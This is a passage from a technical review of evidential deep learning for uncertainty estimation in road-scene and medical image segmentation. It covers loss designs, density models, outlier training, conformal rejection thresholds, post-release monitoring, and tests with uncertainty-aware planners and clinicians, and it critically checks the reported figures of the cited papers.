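A vehicle can flag a sofa without a faithful distribution, as long as vacuity is higher on the sofa than on the road. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this explains why evidential networks often do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues agree that the method can be useful for this, and compare it to energy-based detectors, which also learn to give familiar images large total outputs. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the target vacuity for familiar images is 0.001, so an image with a vacuity of 0.05 would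 stand out even though only 5 per cent of its belief is unassigned.

This reply justifies using vacuity as a score, but not as a share of belief that can be compared between networks. It also depends on the ranking being correct, and large features or feature collapse can make it wrong. Without outlier training, vacuity usually performed worse than softmax entropy on Yu and colleagues' top-down maps.

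Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) respond by simplifying the loss in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*. Their method, Re-EDL, keeps only the squared error between the label and the mean class probabilities. It drops the variance term because that term encourages evidence to grow without limit, and the KL term because it erases information carried by the amount of evidence. Re-EDL also treats the prior count as a setting to tune. The paper reports leading results on several kinds of image and video tests.

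With Re-EDL, Chen and colleagues provide evidence that a simpler method can rank images well, but the theoretical objection still applies. The Re-EDL loss depends only on the mean, so it has the ambiguity that Jürgens and colleagues describe. It also still rewards strong evidence. In the car example, with a prior count of one, increasing the evidence from 10 to 30 units lowers the loss from 0.036 to 0.006.

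Tang and colleagues go the opposite way and extend the KL penalty to every class, including the correct one. They derive this loss from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations. They also replace the last layer. Each class gets a learned reference vector rₖ, and the evidence is

eₖ = softplus(γ(cos(h, rₖ) − m)),

where h stands for the image's features, and γ and m are a scale and a margin. The cosine depends on the direction of the features and ignores their size. With γ = 40 and m = 0.25, for example, no image can receive more than about 30 units for any class, and features three times as large receive exactly the same evidence as before.

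This directly addresses the shipping container example. Tang and colleagues report better detection of unfamiliar images and noise than with earlier evidential methods, in tests that include medical images and driving. But the cosine layer can't separate a horse rider from a cyclist if their features coincide. The new loss also penalises all classes on every training image, so it has the same form as the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed. Their objection still applies despite the Bayesian derivation, because the loss's target depends on the weight of the penalty and not on the amount of data.

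Shen and colleagues' own proposal comes closer to meeting it. They train several classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The uncertainty then comes from disagreement between the classifiers instead of from the labels, and that disagreement shrinks as the data grow. Methods of this kind were generally the best in their tests at detecting both unfamiliar images and errors, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Training takes as much computation as training an ensemble, but the finished network still needs only one pass. The tests used small photographs, so developers of road or medical software would have to repeat them on their own images.

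### Measuring how common the features are

Another remedy builds the missing count into the evidence. Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, fit a density model to the features of each class. The model gives high values where training images are common and low values elsewhere. The Dirichlet parameter is

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ × density of h under class k,

where Nₖ is the number of training images in the class. If the training set has 2,000 cars and the density at some car's features is 0.01, the evidence is 20 and the vacuity with three classes is 0.13. Far from all the training features, where the density might be 0.00001, the evidence is 0.02 and the vacuity is 0.99. The oversized features of the shipping container would probably land in such a region.

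In practice, the gain from density models is less certain. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for them over plain evidential networks, and report that such models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features. These networks still train towards a fixed target. Models of the features did better in Leibig and colleagues' retinal study and in Beemelmanns and colleagues' 3D detectors.

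*Deep Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation under Out-of-Distribution Obstacles* by Ancha, Osteen and Roy (2024) is the closest match for road obstacles. Their network predicts a class for each pixel, estimates the density of the pixel's features, and combines the two in a Dirichlet distribution. It needs no examples of unfamiliar objects. During training it also has to reconstruct small patches of the image from the features, which discourages it from discarding details it doesn't need for classification. The design therefore addresses collapse as well as oversized features. If a horse rider's features collapsed onto those of a cyclist, a density model alone would rate the rider as an ordinary cyclist.

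*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (2025) bases its loss on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The paper reports better results than other uncertainty-based methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of unexpected objects in road scenes. These results support the method's ranking of unfamiliar objects, but they don't show whether the amount of evidence is meaningful.

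### Training with outlier images

The most direct approach is to show the network unfamiliar images during training and train it to produce evidence close to zero for them. Malinin and Gales did this in 2018 with prior networks, which learn a narrow Dirichlet distribution for familiar images and a flat one for outliers. Researchers have also generated outliers artificially. Chen and colleagues describe some methods that create images close to the familiar ones and others that mix close and distant examples.

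Published results are mixed on whether outliers help. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage on CIFAR and attributed this partly to the choice of network design. In driving, outliers clearly helped in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues and helped less with ULOPS.

One likely reason is that the benefit of training with outliers depends on which ones the developer chooses. The loss lowers the evidence for an unknown object only if the object's features are close to those of the outliers. This would explain why Yu and colleagues' detectors did worse when the training examples looked less like the unknown objects. But if the outliers closely resemble a known class, the network may lose evidence for that class too. For example, using auto-rickshaws as outliers may lower the evidence for small cars.

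A network trained with medical outliers can learn to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. This can happen when the familiar scans come from one hospital and the scans of rare diseases come from another, because telling the two scanners apart is enough to satisfy the loss. The network will then detect the outliers in testing, but miss a rare disease at the first hospital and flag healthy patients at the second. To avoid this, the developer needs familiar and outlier images from the same scanners, and should test on diseases that were not among the outliers.

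### Symptoms an engineer can look for

Plotting vacuity against entropy can reveal some of these problems before anyone collects a large set of unfamiliar images. If the losing classes have almost no evidence, as in most of the chest X-ray examples from Ghesu and colleagues, the two measures will rank images almost identically and vacuity will add little. Even where the rankings differ, vacuity still needs to be tested against entropy, since Ev-YOLO's box entropy ranked errors better than vacuity did.

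Retraining the network with a different KL weight is more revealing. The average vacuity should change, since with three classes and a penalty on all of them, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the target from 0.23 to 0.03. But the images' uncertainty ranking should stay roughly the same. If many images move from the most uncertain tenth to the most certain half, the ranking reflects a training setting more than the images. A second run with the same weight but different random starting values shows how much of the movement is due to chance.

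Engineers can also train a model on a quarter, half and all of the data, and compare average vacuity on the same held-out images. If accuracy rises while vacuity stays level, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, vacuity is not measuring a lack of data. It may still be usable for detecting foreign objects, but it is a poor guide to which scenes or diseases need more training examples.

Random noise makes a cheap test for oversized features, because a network that assigns strong evidence to noise will probably do so for some real objects too. When an unfamiliar image does get low vacuity, the size of its features and its nearest neighbours in the training set help to identify the cause:

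| Features of the unfamiliar image | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger than in training, in a similar direction | Evidence grows with feature size | A cosine layer or a density model |
| Ordinary size, close to a known class | Feature collapse | A task that needs more detail, similar outliers, or a new class |
| Ordinary size, far from every known class | The last layer extrapolates | A density model or more varied outliers |

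## Setting and maintaining a rejection threshold

A network that passes these checks still outputs only a map of uncertainties. To use the map, a developer has to choose what the system will accept or reject, combine the uncertainties into a score for each such item, and set a threshold that keeps errors acceptably rare.

What to reject depends on how the user can respond to a rejection. A driving planner needs thresholds for map cells and objects, while deciding whether a radiologist should open a scan requires one score per patient.

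The choice also changes what an error rate means. In an image of two million pixels, a limit of 1 per cent wrong pixels allows 20,000 errors, enough to miss ten of the 2,000-pixel sofas from the earlier example. For an outline, the developer first has to define an error, for instance as a Dice score below some value.

The tolerated error rate depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a hospital considers an undetected error 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review, it should review any case with more than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong.

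### Combining voxels into one score

The simplest score averages the uncertainty over the whole scan, which can hide a small lesion. In a volume of 1,000,000 voxels, a 500-voxel lesion whose vacuity rises from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the mean by only 0.0004.

Averaging over the predicted region, as the DEviS filter does, makes the same change fully visible if the network outlines the lesion. If the network misses the lesion, there is no region to average over, so the system needs another rule, such as scoring the most uncertain 500-voxel patch anywhere in the scan.

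A region's average vacuity also depends on its size. If the outermost layer of voxels in every region has a vacuity of 0.5 and the inside has 0.05, a round lesion 10 voxels across averages 0.27 and an organ 50 voxels across averages 0.10. The lesion's average is higher because a larger share of its voxels are on the edge. A threshold of 0.2 would flag the lesion and accept the organ, although their edges are equally clear.

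One correction is to exclude a band along the boundary, but a band two voxels wide removes almost four fifths of the small lesion, along with any real uncertainty about where it ends. Comparing each region with familiar regions of similar size keeps that information.

Developers can also train a second model to predict the Dice score from several measurements, such as the regional uncertainty, the region's size and the number of separate pieces. Doctors can interpret the predicted score, but the model needs labelled examples of poor outlines, and the relationship it learns at one hospital may not hold at another.

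### Patient thresholds at another hospital

Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024) tested such a relationship on outside data in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*. Their networks outline throat tumours on PET and CT scans for radiotherapy, and are Bayesian rather than evidential. One system is an ensemble of five networks, and the other also applies MC dropout to each of the five.

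The researchers trained the networks on 224 patients from several institutions and fitted a straight line relating uncertainty to Dice score. They set the threshold at the uncertainty corresponding to a Dice of 0.61, the average agreement between experts on these tumours. They then applied it to 67 patients at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, 12 of whom had outlines that scored below 0.61.

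The table gives results for the dropout ensemble, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual passes and is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The values in the last column should be strongly positive.

| Patient score | Patients flagged | Poor outlines among them | Correlation of certainty with Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, whole volume | 32 | 5 | −0.26 |
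| Predictive entropy, predicted tumour | 5 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Expected entropy, whole volume | 39 | 5 | −0.36 |
| Expected entropy, predicted tumour | 34 | 9 | −0.04 |
| Variation in predicted volume | 5 | 4 | 0.72 |

Over the whole volume, patients with higher predictive entropy tended to have better tumour outlines, probably because large tumours have more edge, and so more total uncertainty, but are easier to outline well. When entropy was measured only within the predicted tumour, the correlation reversed, and patients with higher entropy tended to have worse outlines.

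The best score was the variation in predicted volume between passes, which a single evidential pass does not directly provide. According to the abstract, this approach correctly predicts outline quality in 86.6 per cent of cases. Accepting every outline would have been correct in 82.1 per cent of cases, and the threshold missed eight of the twelve poor outlines.

Stricter thresholds did not transfer well either. For the same score, a threshold tied to a Dice of 0.80 in the training hospitals' data referred no patients at MD Anderson, although the average Dice there was only 0.72. A threshold tied to 0.85 referred 20 of the 67 patients, and the rest averaged 0.77. One tied to 0.90 referred all but two. Sahlsten and colleagues note that all their measures tended to be overconfident on the new patients. They had also cropped every scan around the tumour an expert had drawn, so the test provides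 little evidence about tumours the network would miss in a full scan.

*Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning* (Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports that, averaged over five scores, referring about 22 per cent of patients at the 0.85 threshold improved Dice by about 5 per cent.

### Split-conformal calibration

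Split-conformal calibration replaces the fitted line with a threshold that carries a mathematical guarantee. Clissa (2026), in *Conformal Predictions for Scientific Applications*, describes it as a procedure for any trained model, with no assumption about the shape of the data. For a diagnosis with a tolerated error rate α of 10 per cent, it could run as follows:

1. Set aside n = 99 labelled images that played no part in training or tuning.
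2. Give each image a score that is high when the network gave the true class little support, such as one minus that class's probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 90th lowest.
4. For a new image, list every class whose score does not exceed that value. If the value is 0.70, the list contains each class with a probability of at least 0.30.
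5. Accept the diagnosis if the list has exactly one class, and refer the patient otherwise.

The list is guaranteed to contain the true class at least 90 per cent of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This condition is called exchangeability. A new scanner breaks this condition because its images may tend to score higher than those from the old scanner.

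Even when the condition holds, the guarantee limits the error rate across all patients, not among the accepted ones alone. Suppose it permits 100 errors in 1,000 patients. If 800 patients get a single class and the other 200 get longer lists that all include the right answer, all 100 errors can fall among the 800 accepted patients, an error rate of 12.5 per cent.

The guarantee also requires enough independent cases. With 50 patients and a target of 1 per cent, the formula selects the 51st lowest of 50 scores, which does not exist. At least 99 patients are necessary. The millions of voxels in each scan do not reduce this number, because voxels from one person resemble each other.

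*Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to segmentation by giving each pixel a list of possible labels. Calibration keeps the expected loss, such as the share of pixels whose list omits the true label, below a chosen level α. The proof assumes that calibration and test images are drawn independently from the same source.

According to *CONSIGN* (2025), treating every pixel separately makes these lists longer than necessary. It shortens them by using the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which requires a model that can produce several different outlines of one image, such as an ensemble. A standard evidential network gives each pixel its own Dirichlet distribution, so sampling from those distributions produces pixel noise instead of alternative outlines. In medical images, differences in patients' anatomy can similarly make intervals unnecessarily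 wide, so *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty* (2025) calibrates them separately for each organ.

### Thresholds for each class on the streets of Lisbon

Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues combined conformal calibration with evidential networks in *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026). They collected 171,098 images from video recorded on bicycles in several districts of Lisbon, with three classes: path, obstacle and background. Automatic tools drew the labels and people checked only a subset, so an "error" here is a disagreement with a mostly automatic label. No video sequence appeared in both the training and test data.

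The researchers used three existing networks: DINOv2, which learned general image features without labels; Mask2Former, which predicts whole regions; and SegFormer, which is designed for efficient segmentation. After ordinary training, each network had 30 passes of evidential fine-tuning with the squared error, the KL term and a cross-entropy loss. To keep what the networks had already learned, the researchers unfroze the layers gradually and penalised large changes to the weights.

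The system measures aleatoric uncertainty by the expected entropy under the Dirichlet distribution, and epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy. For each predicted class and each measure, the threshold is the largest value that kept the error rate among accepted calibration pixels at or below the target. The system accepts a pixel only if it passes both thresholds for its predicted class.

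This procedure directly limits the error rate among accepted pixels, which is what a user wants. But the usual conformal proof doesn't cover it, because that error rate can both rise and fall as the threshold moves. Requiring pixels to pass both thresholds also weakens the limit. Suppose each threshold alone accepts 1,000 pixels, including the same 10 errors. If only 100 pixels pass both, the error rate rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

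These are the published results for a target of 1 per cent, on test images from Lisbon:

| | Path accepted | Path risk | Obstacle accepted | Obstacle risk | Background accepted | Background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 0.5% | 67.2% | 37.4% | 96.2% | 0.4% |
| Mask2Former | 93.4% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 65.0% | 93.6% | 1.1% |
| SegFormer | 99.2% | 98.0% | 89.1% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

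SegFormer's reported risk of 98 per cent on path cannot be right. Judging by the numbers of rejected pixels, path covers about 35 per cent of the images, so SegFormer would have mislabelled about a third of all pixels, but its overall accuracy was 96 per cent. At a target of 2 per cent, it accepted almost the same path pixels, yet the reported risk is 42 per cent. Badjie and colleagues nevertheless discuss the high path risk as a real failure of the network.

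SegFormer's class names may be mixed up. Its accuracy, precision and recall for "path" fit a class that covers 4.6 per cent of the pixels, the share of obstacles. The high risks may therefore belong to obstacles, as they do for the other two networks, although a risk of 98 per cent would not fit obstacles either. Mask2Former's obstacle risk is also doubtful, because the 90 per cent it reaches at looser targets would mean more wrong obstacle pixels than the network has errors in total.

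DINOv2's values are worrying, though consistent with its overall accuracy. With a 1 per cent target, the system rejected a third of the obstacle pixels and was still wrong on 37 per cent of those it accepted. There was no change of city or camera to explain this.

Part of the cause may be that the thresholds limit errors among pixels predicted to be a class, whereas the table appears to group pixels by their true class, since its totals are identical for all three networks. The difference matters most for rare classes. If 1 per cent of the pixels predicted to be path or background were really obstacles, both classes would meet the target, but the system would have missed about a fifth of all obstacle pixels. A planner needs a limit on missed obstacles as well as on false detections.

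The networks also differed in how well uncertainty separated correct from wrong pixels. Mean mutual information was 0.034 for correct pixels and 0.078 for wrong ones with DINOv2, but 0.222 and 0.224 with Mask2Former. The Mask2Former values are consistent with a vacuity of about 0.8 almost everywhere, so fine-tuning had left that network with hardly any evidence for any class. Its average confidence can be at most about 45 per cent, while its accuracy was 97 per cent. This gap implies an ECE of at least about 52 per cent, so the published 5.2 per cent must come from a different output or have a misplaced decimal point.

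### Whether the thresholds moved to another dataset

Badjie and colleagues also report results on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and conclude that a shift in the data weakens conformal risk control, but they did not apply the Lisbon thresholds to COCO. The appendix lists separate thresholds for the COCO classes they used, which were person, car, bus and background. At the 1 per cent target, DINOv2's aleatoric threshold for background was 0.83 in Lisbon and 0.72 on COCO. The networks must have changed too, since one with outputs for path and obstacle cannot label buses, but the paper doesn't describe how they changed.

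The COCO results therefore show how well refitted thresholds worked. At the 1 per cent target, the risk, meaning the share of accepted pixels that were misclassified, was 1.1 to 1.5 per cent for background, 7 to 9 per cent for people, 13 to 17 per cent for cars and 15 to 19 per cent for buses, even though the system accepted at most 3 per cent of bus pixels. If the calibration images also came from COCO, as the separate thresholds suggest, a shift cannot explain the missed targets.

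Some of these results are also impossible. The paper gives Mask2Former a pixel accuracy of 87 per cent on COCO, but its score for separating background from everything else implies that at least 80 per cent of pixels were wrong. The paper also reports an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.005, but the lowest possible value at 87 per cent accuracy is 0.0086, even with a perfect ranking. The study is useful as a description of the procedure and a warning to check each class, but it doesn't measure how a fixed threshold performs in a new place.

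### Conformal methods for changed data

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in the mix of familiar conditions. Suppose the calibration set has 900 daytime images and 100 night images, and a threshold lets through errors on 1 per cent of the daytime images and 10 per cent of the night images. The overall error rate is 1.9 per cent, but it rises to 5.5 per cent in winter, when half the driving is at night. Giving the night images more weight during calibration shows this rise in advance, so the engineer can tighten the threshold. Weighting cannot show how the network behaves in snow if the calibration set contains no images of snow.

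Adaptive conformal methods tighten the threshold after each error and relax it slightly after each correct prediction. They can follow a gradual change, but they need the correct label soon after each prediction. A hospital may get a biopsy result weeks later, and a car never gets labels for most of what it passes. Badjie and colleagues leave calibration under distribution shift to future work.

### Monitoring after release

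In their review of Alzheimer's imaging, Chen and colleagues advise reassessing uncertainty on external data and not assuming that one threshold suits every setting. After release, the first signs of change have to come from measurements that need no labels.

Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, developed such a monitor at ZF, a German supplier of car parts. They apply MC dropout to a trained segmentation network, run five passes per image, and average the disagreement between passes over all pixels. If the average crosses a threshold, the system can warn the driver, slow the car down or bring it to a safe state.

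They trained one network only on daytime images and another only on clear-weather images, then tested both on real images from other conditions. For the daytime network, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.68 by day, 0.77 at night and 0.68 at dawn. For the clear-weather network, it was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The monitor therefore ranked images about as well in new conditions as in familiar ones, which is better than the evidential top-down maps did in artificial snow.

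Vogt and colleagues do not test an alarm threshold, so the number of false alarms and missed failures is unknown. Averaging uncertainty over the image also works better for night or rain, which affect most pixels, than for a single strange object. The average can hide such an object as easily as a small lesion.

Running one pass per video frame and comparing successive frames saves computing time, but motion between frames then raises the measured uncertainty. Using nine frames instead of three raised the average uncertainty from 0.033 to 0.065, and lower frame rates raised it to 0.118. A threshold set for slow traffic could therefore trigger alarms on a motorway. An evidential network avoids this problem because it estimates uncertainty from a single frame.

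The rejection rate is even easier to monitor. At the referral rates of FMUE, the retinal system, a clinic expecting 5 referrals among its first 50 patients on a new scanner would see about 24. The clinic should track this rate separately for each scanner, site and patient group, because a change at a small site can be hard to see when its data are combined with a large site's.

An unsafe system can have a steady rejection rate. For example, a monitor based on YOLOv8x's entropy would have raised no alarm while the detector failed on unfamiliar images. Someone therefore has to label a random sample of accepted predictions. Doctors' corrections to referred cases can't replace this sample, because they include none of the errors the system accepted.

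A small labelled sample is enough to detect a large rise in the error rate among accepted predictions. If the rate has risen to 18 per cent, as in the earlier example of a new scanner, a random sample of 20 has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Confirming a low rate takes far more labels, because concluding with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent requires about 300 accepted cases with no errors.

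### When to refit

A new scanner, camera, image-processing software or version of the network requires a new threshold, even if monitoring shows nothing unusual. Retraining can change how much evidence the network outputs without changing its accuracy. A change in the disease mix or the season requires checking the existing threshold on newly labelled data.

The new calibration data have to come from the new conditions and be labelled independently of the network. Split-conformal calibration needs at least 19 cases for a 5 per cent target, plus separate cases to check the result. If thresholds are set per class, each class needs its own cases, which are hardest to collect for rare diseases and unusual road users.

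When referrals overwhelm a clinic, raising the threshold until the rejection rate returns to its old level reduces the workload, but it also accepts the extra errors that caused some of the referrals. If no threshold meets the target at a workable rejection rate, the network needs retraining. Until the clinic has enough labels to know whether any threshold works, an expert should read every scan from the new machine.

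## Use in vehicles and clinics

Almost every result so far comes from recorded images. Such tests can show whether uncertainty is higher where a network is wrong, but they can't show what happens in practice, where a car may respond too late to a correct warning or a doctor may ignore one.

Simulation gives stronger evidence if the network's output controls a virtual car. Tests in a research vehicle add real sensors and a real track. In medicine, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which a network processes patients' scans as they arrive but doctors don't see the results. A product in daily use would give the strongest evidence. Among the studies described here, tests of Dirichlet-based and other evidential networks have gone no further than simulation in driving and recorded data in medicine. The tests with a real vehicle and with doctors evaluate related methods instead.

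### Keeping a distance that depends on the uncertainty

*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) passed evidential uncertainty to a motion planner in the CARLA simulator. The planner uses model predictive control, which means it plans 40 steps ahead, applies only the first steering and acceleration command, and then plans again. The minimum distance it must keep from an obstacle grows with the uncertainty about the obstacle's position.

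The perception network outputs a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution for the position along each axis of the ground, as in deep evidential regression. The planner converts this into a safety margin as follows:

1. It takes the region that holds 90 per cent of the distribution's probability. This gives a range of plausible mean positions and a largest plausible standard deviation, σ.
2. It assumes the worst combination, with the mean as close to the car as the range allows and the noise at its largest.
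3. It guards against the average of the worst 10 per cent of positions under that assumption, which for a normal distribution lies 1.755σ from the mean.

The margin along each axis is therefore half the width of the range of means, plus 1.755σ. For a familiar object, the mean might lie within 0.2 metres of the prediction and σ might be 0.3 metres, giving a margin of 0.73 metres. For an unfamiliar object, these values might be 0.8 and 0.7 metres, giving a margin of 2.03 metres.

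Ham and Ahn replace the obstacle with a larger circle to keep the calculation fast. In the example, an obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres grows to 3.1 metres if it is familiar and 5.0 metres if it is not. Their formula enlarges it to 2.1 metres even when there is no uncertainty, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the increase.

Ham and Ahn tested the planner with one stationary obstacle. The evidential network had trained only on cars. The familiar scene had a car as the obstacle and the LiDAR at the same height as in training, while the unfamiliar scene had a motorcycle and the LiDAR at a different height. Each planner made 100 runs per scene. The distance in the table is the closest approach to the obstacle's estimated centre, presumably in metres, averaged over successful runs.

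| Planner | Familiar, reached goal | Familiar, distance | Unfamiliar, reached goal | Unfamiliar, collided | Unfamiliar, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single predicted position | 100 | 2.6 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Spread of five predictions | 93 | 5.5 | 72 | 28 | 6.8 |
| Same, with a fixed allowance for error | 29 | 7.7 | 65 | 2 | 11.4 |
| Earlier evidential formula | 78 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| Ham and Ahn | 100 | 5.0 | 95 | 2 | 8.0 |

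No planner collided in the familiar scene. In the unfamiliar scene, the planner that relied on a single prediction crashed every time, while the evidential planner crashed in two of 100 runs and reached its goal in 95. The planner with a fixed allowance for error also crashed twice, but it got stuck far more often and took about five times as long to compute each plan. Two collisions in 100 runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 7 per cent.

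The earlier evidential formula did not work at all in the unfamiliar scene, where it was most needed. It relies on the variance of the noise variance, which exists only if the parameter α is above 2. Evidence was scarce in that scene, so α was too low and the formula was undefined. An engineer who converts evidence into an action should check that the conversion still works when there is hardly any evidence.

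Ham and Ahn conclude that only their method is more cautious when perception is uncertain, but both planners based on five predictions also kept a greater distance in the unfamiliar scene. The reported driving cost, which penalises leaving the planned route and abrupt control changes, is also puzzling. The evidential planner's cost was about 90 times that of the single-prediction planner in the familiar scene, yet it fell by 99 per cent in the unfamiliar scene, where the car made a wider detour.

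The comparison lacks a planner with a large fixed margin. One that always stayed eight metres away might have avoided the motorcycle just as well, and including it would show how much the car gains by adapting its margin.

The test was also easier than an encounter with an unknown object. An ordinary YOLOv8 detector found the obstacle first, and its training set, COCO, includes motorcycles. The obstacle was unfamiliar only to the network that estimated its 3D position. A wider margin would not help with an object that the detector missed. The planner used a single reading from the start of each run, whereas a real car would measure again as it approached.

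### Slowing down a race car

Manchingal and colleagues built uncertainty estimates into the software of a student race car that drives itself between traffic cones. A network classifies the track ahead into seven layouts, from a hard left to a hard right. It can assign belief to a set of layouts, such as "medium or hard left", so it uses belief functions rather than a Dirichlet distribution. It classified 75.5 per cent of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for an ordinary network.

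The software scales each speed request according to the entropy of the prediction before the request reaches the motors. Below an entropy of 2.2, the car keeps the full requested speed. Between 2.2 and 2.6, the software cuts the speed in stages to 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the request, and at 2.6 or above it stops the car.

These thresholds are lenient. Seven equally likely layouts have an entropy of 2.81 bits, and four have 2.0 bits. If the network assigned equal probability to a straight, a hard left, a hard right and an easy right, the car would not slow down.

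The entropy also doesn't reflect how dangerous a mistake is. When the network mistook a hard right for an easy left, its mean entropy was 2.31, enough to cut the speed to 80 per cent. When it mistook a hard right for a medium right, a much less dangerous error, the mean was 2.45, which would cut the speed to 60 per cent. These averages may come from very few images.

On a normal lap, the software mostly slowed the car briefly at the harder turns. On a track with fallen and scattered cones, it slowed the car for long stretches and sometimes almost stopped it. This shows that a network's uncertainty can control speed in real time, but Manchingal and colleagues don't report collisions, lap times or the number of cones hit, with or without the scaling. They also didn't run the controller with the ordinary network's entropy.

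None of the driving studies described here puts a Dirichlet-based network in control of a real car. Researchers from NVIDIA worked on the 3D detector that looks for missed objects, and the dropout monitor for night and snow came from the supplier ZF, but a company's involvement in a study doesn't show that its products use the method. Only technical documents or a clear statement from the manufacturer or supplier could show whether any production car has an evidential output.

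### Belief functions in a safety analysis

A LiDAR can work as designed and still miss a cyclist in fog. Engineers call protection against such hazards the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the standard ISO 21448 defines. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) applies belief functions to one such hazard.

In Patel and Jung's scenario, a car travels at 60 km/h on a narrow country road in rain and patches of fog. It is preparing to overtake a cyclist riding at 20 km/h while a lorry approaches at 70 km/h. The LiDAR detector can detect the cyclist, detect the lorry, miss an object, or report one that isn't there. Patel and Jung used simulation data to assign belief to these outcomes under different conditions, such as light or heavy rain, and combined the beliefs with Yager's rule.

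They measured uncertainty as the gap between plausibility and belief. Belief counts only the evidence for an outcome, while plausibility counts everything that doesn't contradict it. If 0.3 of the belief mass supports "cyclist", 0.2 supports other outcomes and 0.5 is unassigned, then "cyclist" has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8, so the gap is 0.5. When mass is assigned only to single outcomes, the gap equals the unassigned share, which is also what vacuity measures.

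Rain intensity, LiDAR performance and surface type caused high uncertainty, measured as the gap between belief and plausibility, while fog density and laser pulse scattering caused little. When Patel and Jung then measured how much belief and plausibility varied between conditions, scattering and rain ranked highest. An engineer could choose different improvements depending on the measure used, because the gap indicates where evidence is missing, while the variance indicates which conditions change the result.

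The study does not train an evidential network or check whether uncertainty was higher when the detector was wrong. Patel and Jung acknowledge that assigning the beliefs involves subjective judgement, that the results depend on the combination rule, and that the analysis ignores time. Time matters here because the car and the lorry approach each other at 36 metres a second.

Patel and Jung describe SOTIF as identifying and reducing the risks that come from a system's limitations. A manufacturer could do much of this work with an ordinary detector, for example by measuring its errors in fog and preventing the car from overtaking in dense fog. Knowing and reporting a system's limits is a different task from calculating an uncertainty for each detection. Similarly, in a hospital, a manual can include a warning that accuracy falls on other scanners even if the network never flags a scan.

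### What doctors do with an uncertainty map

Loftus and colleagues found in 2022 that studies of uncertainty in healthcare rarely used it to build trust among patients or clinicians. Researchers have since begun to show uncertainty maps to doctors, though the maps in the studies below come from ensembles and dropout rather than evidential models.

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (2025), Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues asked four experienced oncologists to correct outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, the oncologists corrected the same outlines again with a coloured map showing where ten networks disagreed.

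Three of them worked faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell by 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0 minutes, or 14 to 33 per cent. The fourth only estimated the time and gave the same figure for both rounds. Because everyone worked without the map first, some of the saving may come from practice.

The oncologists also changed half as many voxels in the areas of lowest uncertainty. Rogowski and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the network. That trust could save needless work or leave confident mistakes in place, and the study has no independent outline to show which happened. The original outlines needed little correction, with average Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99 against the versions the oncologists corrected without the map. Maps could have a different effect on scans from a new hospital, where networks make more confident mistakes. One concern in the written feedback was that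 less experienced doctors might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

With the map, the oncologists as a group rated the rectum outlines slightly lower and were less confident in their final prostate outlines. Lower confidence can be appropriate, but only if it leads to better corrections.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty maps from MC dropout with nine physicians, from residents to senior doctors. Each physician reviewed 30 scans, half with a map and half without. With the map, the average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and reviews took less time, with residents benefiting most.

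Duan and colleagues chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with medium ones and ten with poor ones. A useful uncertainty map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, so higher average trust is not necessarily an improvement. The map highlighted the faulty area in 80 per cent of obvious failures, but only five scans had such failures. The physicians rated the outlines without correcting them, so the study doesn't show whether the map led to better treatment plans.

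Duan and colleagues also applied a fixed uncertainty threshold, set at one hospital, to 50 patients from two others, and report that it caught 84.3 per cent of poor outlines. No whole number of patients out of 50 or fewer gives that percentage, so either the calculation counted something other than patients or the figure is wrong. They had also excluded 34 scans with severe metal artefacts and 18 with tiny lesions from the original 300, although a clinic would especially want a warning about scans like these.

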